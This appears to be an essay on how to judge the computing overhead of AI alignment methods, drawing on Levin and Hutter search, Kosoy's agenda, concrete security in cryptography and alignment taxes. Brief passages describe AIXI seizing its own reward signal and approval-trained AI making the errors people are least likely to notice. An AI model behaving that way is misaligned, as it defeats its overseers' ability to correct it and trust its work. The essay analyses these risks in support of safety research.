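The essay's central example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued correctly that it must contain a hidden person. He also argued that no machine could play chess at all, because no move follows from the last by necessity, as the steps of a calculation do. Claude Shannon showed in 1950 how a machine could play perfectly:

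1. List every legal continuation of the game to its end. There are finitely many, because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.
2. Mark each final position as a win, loss or draw.
3. Work backwards, choosing for each player the move with the best guaranteed result.

Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games. Listing them at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁰³ years. Because ordinary chess has a fixed board, that time is a constant, so an asymptotic bound would not show that the listing is impractical.

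Shannon then described a practical approximation that looks only a few moves ahead and scores positions by the pieces left. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, with the help of several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't change the final choice. Unlike Poe, Shannon could write a program for chess given unlimited computing power. According to *Unbounded analysis*, someone who can't do this for a task doesn't yet understand what the task requires.

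Chess is a favourable example because Deep Blue, like the unbounded solution, searched through possible moves. Sorting is a less favourable one. With unlimited computing power, a program could sort a list by trying every order until it found the right one. A list of 20 names has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, but a good sorting method works differently and needs fewer than 100 comparisons. An unbounded solution proves that the task is well defined, but the practical solution may have nothing in common with it.

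Unbounded analysis can also make a failure impossible to explain away. AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical description of an ideal agent. It considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. But because its definition is exact, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, and nobody could reply that they had misread the design.

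The essay warns against two mistakes. One is to assume away the difficult part. For example, an AI system with unlimited computing power could check whether a successor would keep its goals by simulating it exactly. But this requires the first system to be larger than the second, so it doesn't show how a system could safely build one more capable than itself. The other mistake is to represent the difficult part with a symbol, such as a term for "the expected harm from damaging my own hardware", without saying how to calculate it. If a paper was easy to write, it may have made one of these mistakes.

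Christiano doesn't dismiss this kind of work. He limited his standard to research meant to lead directly to concrete systems, and thought a convincing analysis of such systems would need significant conceptual progress. But he argued that if people present an unbounded solution as a plan because alignment will be easy once computers are faster, they should be able to do it now, or at least explain how the extra computing power will help.

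### Search algorithms with the best possible growth rate

An algorithm can have an excellent bound and still be far from usable, as two examples show. Leonid Levin published the first, universal search, in 1973. It works on any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. It runs every possible program at once and checks their outputs. A program of l bits gets about 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so shorter programs get more, and with a suitable encoding the shares never add up to more than one.

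If some program of l bits finds and checks the answer in T steps, universal search finds an answer in at most about

2ˡ × T steps.

Levin's search would need about a million steps for a 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps on its own. The factor 2ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits, depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, so big-O notation omits it. If any program can factor numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, Levin's search already does too, although nobody knows whether such a program exists.

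| Length of the fastest program | Constant factor |
|---|---|
| 100 bits (about 12 characters) | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 bits (125 characters) | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 8,000 bits (1,000 characters) | about 10²⁴⁰⁸ |

In 2002, Hutter published an algorithm that reduces the factor to 5. It needs an exact specification of the problem instead of an easy way to check answers, and divides its time between three activities:

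- It spends a tenth searching through all possible proofs for ones showing that some program meets the specification within a stated time.
- It spends another tenth calculating those time limits for the input at hand.
- It spends the remaining four-fifths running the program with the lowest limit found so far, restarting with twice as many steps whenever the program doesn't finish.

Restarting wastes at most a factor of 4, and 4 divided by four-fifths is 5. For any program with a provable time limit t, the total is at most

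5 × t + d × (the time needed to calculate t) + c.

The numbers d and c don't depend on the input, but c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A proof of only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, makes c more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, and proving even a short sorting program correct takes a much longer proof than that.

Hutter's algorithm therefore matched the growth rate of every provably correct way to multiply matrices more than twenty years before OpenAI's 2026 proofs settled the best exponent at 9/4, but it didn't help anyone find that exponent. Both algorithms work without any insight into the problem, so a researcher can achieve the best possible growth rate without learning how to solve the problem. The algorithms lack the knowledge that would make a method fast, and the constant reflects the time they spend searching for it.

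Neither algorithm would solve alignment, even on an unlimited computer. Levin's needs a test that recognises a correct answer, and Hutter's needs a formal statement of what counts as one. Nobody can yet write such a test or statement for "does what its users intend". If somebody could, a procedure with Hutter's bound would produce aligned behaviour with an overhead of 400% on large enough tasks. It would meet the constant-factor standard even though nobody could ever run it.

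### Kosoy's case for polynomial bounds

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, accepts idealised models but doesn't think theory should stop there. Her research programme, described in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), starts from AIXI and tries to repair its faults, the first of which is that it ignores limits on computing. Restricting the programs AIXI considers, for instance by penalising slow ones, typically makes it computable but still far too slow. Kosoy therefore looks for agents that can learn to act nearly optimally in polynomial time.

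A polynomial bound matters to her partly because limits on computing power change the problem to be solved, as well as how efficient the solution must be. AIXI can consider every computable world, but an agent with limited computing power can consider only worlds simple enough for it to simulate. The real world isn't one of them, partly because it contains other agents as complicated as the one doing the simulating. If Alice tries to predict Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. A theory of alignment that assumed unlimited computing power could miss such difficulties.

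Requiring efficient learning also shows which assumptions researchers have to make. Suppose an agent earns a reward only by typing a secret password of binary digits, and gets no hint when it is partly right. With 20 digits, it needs about half a million attempts on average. With 40, it needs about 550 billion, although this world's description is only 20 digits longer. No agent can learn every simply described world quickly, so a useful theorem must either exclude such worlds or allow for slow learning in them. Irreversible mistakes cause a similar problem. When they are possible, even approximating the best behaviour is NP-hard, so most theorists expect that no polynomial-time method exists.

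The agents known to learn in polynomial time avoid these problems by assuming a very simple world. In the basic case, this world has few possible states and every mistake is reversible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that such models are too weak to describe the real world, so none of Kosoy's agents is both efficient and sophisticated.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes work towards formally proving that alignment methods succeed under clearly stated assumptions. She compares this with cryptography, where a proof can show that a protocol is secure but can't stop somebody from using their birthday as a password. Developers would still have to check that the assumptions hold for the system they build.

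Christiano would object that a polynomial bound permits too much, including squaring the cost of a system. Kosoy also wants more than a polynomial bound, but for a different reason. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said that an algorithm that does nothing is perfectly safe but useless, because safe AI has to be powerful enough to defend people against dangerous AI. It therefore has to reach a certain level of ability by a certain date. A method with a constant overhead of 200% might do so even if one whose overhead vanishes only for enormous systems does not.

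The date also matters for the theory. In the same interview, Kosoy expected AI that threatens human survival to be several decades away, later than many people worried about the risk believed. In 2023, she was fairly optimistic that her programme would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time.

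## How should a proposal with a large constant-factor cost be judged?

A developer deciding whether to use an alignment method with a large overhead needs to know how large it is for a particular model, not just how fast it grows. Cryptographers had a similar problem with security proofs that held only for large enough keys, and in the 1990s some began to prove bounds that specified every constant. Alignment researchers could state overhead in the same way, and a developer could then check how much of a system's work a large constant factor would affect.

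### Concrete security

Cryptographers usually argue that a scheme is secure by giving a reduction, which turns any program that breaks the scheme into one that solves a hard problem, such as factoring a large number. In the early proofs, both programs only had to run in polynomial time. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, objected that practitioners need numbers, such as how much attacker computation a scheme can withstand. Theorists replied that anyone could work these out from the proofs. Bellare agreed, but thought that leaving the numbers implicit gave researchers too little reason to look for proofs with better ones.

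He and Phillip Rogaway developed an alternative called concrete security. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, recalls that they started with block ciphers, which scramble data in blocks of a fixed size. DES, the most popular at the time, used 64-bit blocks and a 56-bit key. Since neither size can grow, trying all 2⁵⁶ keys takes constant time, so DES is trivially broken by an asymptotic definition. At first they thought this made a proof impossible. They then measured an attacker's chance of success, given its running time and the number of messages it sees, instead of classifying ciphers as secure or insecure.

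With Joe Kilian, they applied this to CBC-MAC, a standard way to compute a short tag that proves where a message came from. Suppose an attacker sees the tags of q messages, each m blocks long. Its chance of forging a tag for a new message exceeds the insecurity of the cipher itself by at most

2 × m² × q² / 2ᵇ,

where b is the block size in bits. For AES, a newer cipher with 128-bit blocks, and a billion messages of one kilobyte, this comes to about 3 in 10¹⁷. For DES, it comes to more than 1,700, and since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem guarantees nothing. To keep the added risk below one in a million, a DES user would have to change keys after about 24,000 such messages.

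*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) did the same for common encryption methods. It also presented attacks that matched its bounds, so no better proof could improve those bounds much.

### A proof that rules out no attacker

The Blum–Blum–Shub generator produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a secret number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large number n, and outputting the last few bits of each remainder. Anyone who can tell the output from random bits can factor n. Outputting on the order of log log n bits per squaring is safe, according to an asymptotic theorem. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, describe how people inferred from this that a 768-bit n allows 9 bits per squaring, because log₂ 768 is about 9.6.

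The constants show what this is worth. *A Survey of Results on the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Number Generator* gives a formula for factoring time that comes to about 3 × 10²⁰ clock cycles for a 768-bit number. It also describes a reduction that turns an attacker on the generator into a factoring program. If the attacker takes T cycles, the factoring program takes at least

36 × k × log₂ k × ((2ʲ − 1) × M / ε)² × T

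cycles, where k is the length of n in bits, j is the number of bits output per squaring, M is the length of the output and ε is the attacker's advantage over guessing. With k = 768, j = 9, an output of about a million bits and ε = ½, this is about 3 × 10²³ × T. The factoring program is faster than known methods only if T is below a thousandth of a clock cycle. Every real attacker takes longer than that, so the theorem rules out none of them. Koblitz and Menezes report the same outcome for two older proofs. One limits the attacker's time to a huge negative number of steps, and the other to 2 raised to a large negative power.

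A guarantee against real attackers takes a lot of computation. The survey reports a recommendation to use a 6,800-bit n and output 5 bits per squaring, to withstand attacks of 2¹⁰⁰ cycles. With ordinary multiplication, squaring time grows with the square of the length, so each output bit would take about 140 times as much work as in the 768-bit version.

The debate protocol for uncertain judgements is also unlikely to be used in the way its proof assumes. Its theorem requires about 20 million human judgements even in a favourable case. A developer who collected a thousand judgements might still get good results, but couldn't cite the theorem as evidence of safety.

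### What a loose proof is good for

Koblitz and Menezes use the term "tightness gap" for the factor that a reduction loses, after allowing for the two programs' chances of success. A large gap may only mean that nobody has found a better proof. Sometimes a stronger assumption closes it, or there is a convincing informal argument that it doesn't matter in practice. But a gap may also reflect a real weakness. For example, one natural proof about message tags loses a factor equal to the number of users, and a known attack gains exactly that factor. Koblitz and Menezes therefore think nobody should dismiss a large gap as minor until a real weakness has been ruled out.

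In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård defends loose proofs. He agrees that they don't help anyone choose a key size, but says they show that a design has no shortcut around the hard problem. His example is an older encryption standard based on RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the standard without breaking RSA, by exploiting a flaw in how the standard used it. Any polynomial reduction from RSA, however loose, would have ruled out that attack. Damgård says design errors usually take this form.

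Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) makes a more general case for rigorous proofs. Attackers act after the designer has finished, usually in ways the designer didn't foresee, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide to what they will do. Goldreich was replying to a paper by Koblitz and Menezes, whose claims he called "utterly wrong", but Koblitz and Menezes also accept that proofs rule out whole categories of attack.

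Loose cost bounds for alignment have a similar, limited use. The theorem that honest debaters need on the order of T log T steps shows that, unlike earlier designs, the protocol doesn't force them into an exponential search. That is a reason to work on the protocol, but a developer can't use the bound to decide how much computing to buy.

### What an alignment proposal should state

A concrete theorem in cryptography specifies the attacker's time, the number of messages the attacker sees and the attacker's chance of success. A comparable statement about an alignment method would specify which extra resource the method needs, because a million extra computing steps and a million extra human judgements are very different burdens. It would also specify the level of safety the method achieves, since a developer can cut almost any overhead by accepting more failures.

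The baseline matters just as much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites a study of add-on modules that give web agents skills and memory. With their hidden computing counted, the modules rarely beat a plain agent that could generate the same amount of text. An alignment method that seems to improve a model may likewise be benefiting from extra computing.

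The statement also needs a growth variable, and a measured or estimated constant at a named scale, such as "12% for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations". Three proposals with published costs each leave something out:

| | Anthropic's later classifiers | ARC's explanations | Doubly-efficient debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing per query | Computing for training | Steps per debater |
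| Baseline | Claude Opus 4.0 without classifiers | The training run | A version of the task that people could check |
| Growth variable | None given | Training time | Length of the checkable task |
| Constant | About 1% | Not stated | Not stated |

Finally, the statement should separate what developers pay once, what they pay for each model, and what they pay for each query. Suppose each model costs $1 billion to train and $2 billion to run over its lifetime. Suppose also that a method costs $200 million to develop and $30 million to apply to each model, and adds 2% to the cost of running the model.

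| Models that use the method | Development, per model | Application | Running | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $30 million | $40 million | 9% |
| 10 | $20 million | $30 million | $40 million | 3% |
| 100 | $2 million | $30 million | $40 million | 2.4% |

The overhead would be 9% for a company that plans to build one model and less than 3% for an industry that shared the method. Someone given only the total for the first model couldn't tell these situations apart.

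### Large factors on small jobs

Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* explains why a very large overhead can be acceptable when AI systems do alignment research. These systems don't have to win customers, so the total cost matters. If alignment research for a new AI system would cost 1% of the system's development budget without any alignment tax, a 1,000% tax raises it to 11%. Leike thought a tax of 10 or even 100 times the original cost could be acceptable, depending on how much work there is to do. The table applies both taxes to research of different sizes, as a share of the new system's budget.

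| Research before tax | With a 10-fold tax (1,000%) | With a 100-fold tax (10,000%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 11% | 101% |
| 6% | 66% | 606% |

The 1% was only an illustration. The last row uses a figure from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week and includes all safety work as a share of research computing, so it doesn't measure Leike's quantity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together. But if the research needed 6% of the budget, even the 10-fold tax would be a heavy burden.

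Leike added that the arithmetic works only if the tax isn't much higher for the next generation than for the current one. Otherwise the taxes compound. If the tax started at 1,000% and doubled with each generation, research that would cost 1% of the budget untaxed would cost 11% in the first generation, then 21%, 41%, 81%, and 161% in the fifth.

He also considered a case in which a fixed amount of research finds a solution that works for every later system. Success then depends only on whether people can raise enough money in time. If the research would cost $100 million before tax and people could raise $50 billion, they could afford a 100-fold tax, which would raise the cost to about $10 billion, but not a 1,000-fold tax, which would raise it to about $100 billion. In both cases, delay still matters, because alignment research that falls behind AI progress is of little use unless developers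 slow down or pause.

Early automated alignment research has been very cheap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude that spent a combined 800 hours over five days looking for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in seven days. The work cost about $18,000, so even a 100-fold increase would have kept it under $2 million. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) estimate that the model's computing costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. A method that made the AI researcher 37 times as expensive would therefore only raise its cost to about that of a human. This comparison excludes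 the cost of the chips both need for experiments.

The results may not carry over to production models, though. Anthropic tried the best method from its experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training setup and found no statistically significant improvement. The methods in Chen and colleagues' study worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the AI researchers had trained on, but even these larger models were small.

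Both experiments also had automatic scores, which much alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. If ten papers rely on the same false assumption, people who treat them as independent will be far too confident that the next model is safe. That model may then help to assess its own successor. More computing doesn't fix this by itself, so a developer willing to accept a 10-fold tax should probably spend much of it on checking the research.

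### Using an expensive method selectively

A large factor is also more acceptable if it applies to few tasks, as with the vetted agents reserved for dangerous actions. If a method takes 50 times the resources and is used on 2% of equal-sized tasks, it adds 0.02 × 49, or 98%, to the total. To keep the overhead at 10%, the developer could use the method on only about one task in 490.

This assumes that the developer can pick out the right tasks. Suppose 2% of tasks are dangerous, and a filter catches them all but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The expensive method then runs on 6.9% of tasks, and the overhead is 338%, most of it from false alarms. A filter that flags fewer tasks would save money but might miss some dangerous ones, which would then get no protection. When the factor is this large, improving the filter may be worth more than reducing the factor.

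### Computing and waiting time

Using fifty times as much computing doesn't necessarily take fifty times as long. A model that normally answers in two seconds could write 50 answers at once on separate chips, and a checker could choose among them with little delay. But a debate of 50 statements, each a reply to the last, would take 100 seconds at two seconds each, however many chips the developer had. Rogaway mentions the same problem with the message authentication code CBC-MAC, which can't be used at very high speeds because it has to finish each block before starting the next.

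The difference between parallel and sequential computing is larger in training. If one run takes 30 days, fifty independent runs also take 30 days on fifty times as many chips, but fifty runs that each depend on the previous one take more than four years. A developer that already uses all its chips can't run the independent copies side by side, so extra computing delays it too. A proposal should therefore state both its total computing and the length of its longest chain of dependent steps.

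### Training a cheaper model on the outputs

Distillation, which keeps iterated amplification from rerunning its earlier layers, can also spread the overhead of a compute-heavy system over many queries, because that system is used only to write training examples for an ordinary model. Suppose the compute-heavy system uses 50 units of computing per answer and the ordinary model uses 1. A million training answers take 50 million units. If the trained model then answers a billion queries, producing the examples adds only 5% to the computing needed to run it, and training adds some more. Using the compute-heavy system for every query would have added 4,900%.

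But a guarantee about the high-overhead system doesn't automatically cover the model trained to imitate it. That model may match its teacher on the training questions and behave differently on others. Koblitz and Menezes describe a cautionary case from cryptography. Hugo Krawczyk made a key-agreement protocol faster by leaving out a validation step that his security proof seemed to make unnecessary. The proof was flawed, and some versions of the faster protocol were open to an attack that the missing step would have prevented.

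Bowkis and colleagues worry more about tasks where nobody can evaluate the result than about the difference between training and real use. Developers can narrow that difference by continuing to train a model on the queries it receives. For a distilled model, though, this means repeatedly running the expensive system to get new answers, so part of the one-off cost becomes a recurring one.

The expensive system can also check a random sample of the cheaper model's answers. Checking one in a thousand adds another 5%, which may be enough for a service where mistakes are easy to correct. Random checks miss rare failures, so the developer would have to run the expensive system before each action that could cause a catastrophe.

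### Two proposals compared

Suppose a developer can choose between two equally safe methods. The fixed method always costs 50 times the baseline, an overhead of 4,900%. The growing method has an overhead of 5% today, which rises with the square root of baseline compute. If x is baseline compute as a multiple of today's, the two cost the same when

0.05 × √x = 49,

so √x is 980 and x is about 960,000. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth in training compute each year, developers would reach that size in 8.6 years.

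| Years from now | Baseline compute | Overhead of the growing method | Overhead of the fixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 4,900% |
| 2 | 25 | 25% | 4,900% |
| 4 | 625 | 125% | 4,900% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 625% | 4,900% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 3,125% | 4,900% |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 15,625% | 4,900% |

Only the fixed method is competitive by the constant-factor standard, but a commercial product today could use only the growing method. After about ten months, the growing method's overhead would exceed the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive, though it would stay at 5% for a company that kept its product at today's size.

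If alignment research takes 1% of a new system's budget, the fixed method raises that share to 50% and the growing method raises it to 1.05%. The developer could afford either, but has no reason to pay for the fixed method yet. After ten years of growth, the growing method would raise the cost of the same research to 157% of the budget, and the fixed method would be the better choice.

Selective use can bring the crossover much closer if only the fixed method can be limited to certain tasks. The growing method might change how the whole model is trained, so that nobody can switch it off for harmless tasks. The fixed method, used on 2% of tasks, would then have an overhead of 98%, and the growing method would exceed that in 3.7 years, once baseline compute had grown 384-fold. If the developer can limit both methods to the same 2% of tasks, the crossover doesn't move.

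The date also depends on numbers that researchers would know only roughly. If overhead grew as the 0.6 power of compute instead of the square root, the original crossover would come after 7.1 years. If it grew as the 0.4 power, the crossover would come after 10.7 years. If researchers cut the fixed method's compute use from 50 times the baseline to 5 times, as they have managed with some algorithms but not others, the crossover would come after 5.4 years.

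Well before 8.6 years, however, a developer acting alone might be unable to use either method without falling behind. A six-month lead offsets a total requirement of about 3.2 times the baseline compute if effective compute grows tenfold a year. The growing method would pass that level in about 4.7 years, when the fixed method would still need 50 times the baseline. By then, researchers would have to greatly reduce the overhead of one of the methods, or the developer's rivals would have to accept a similar overhead.
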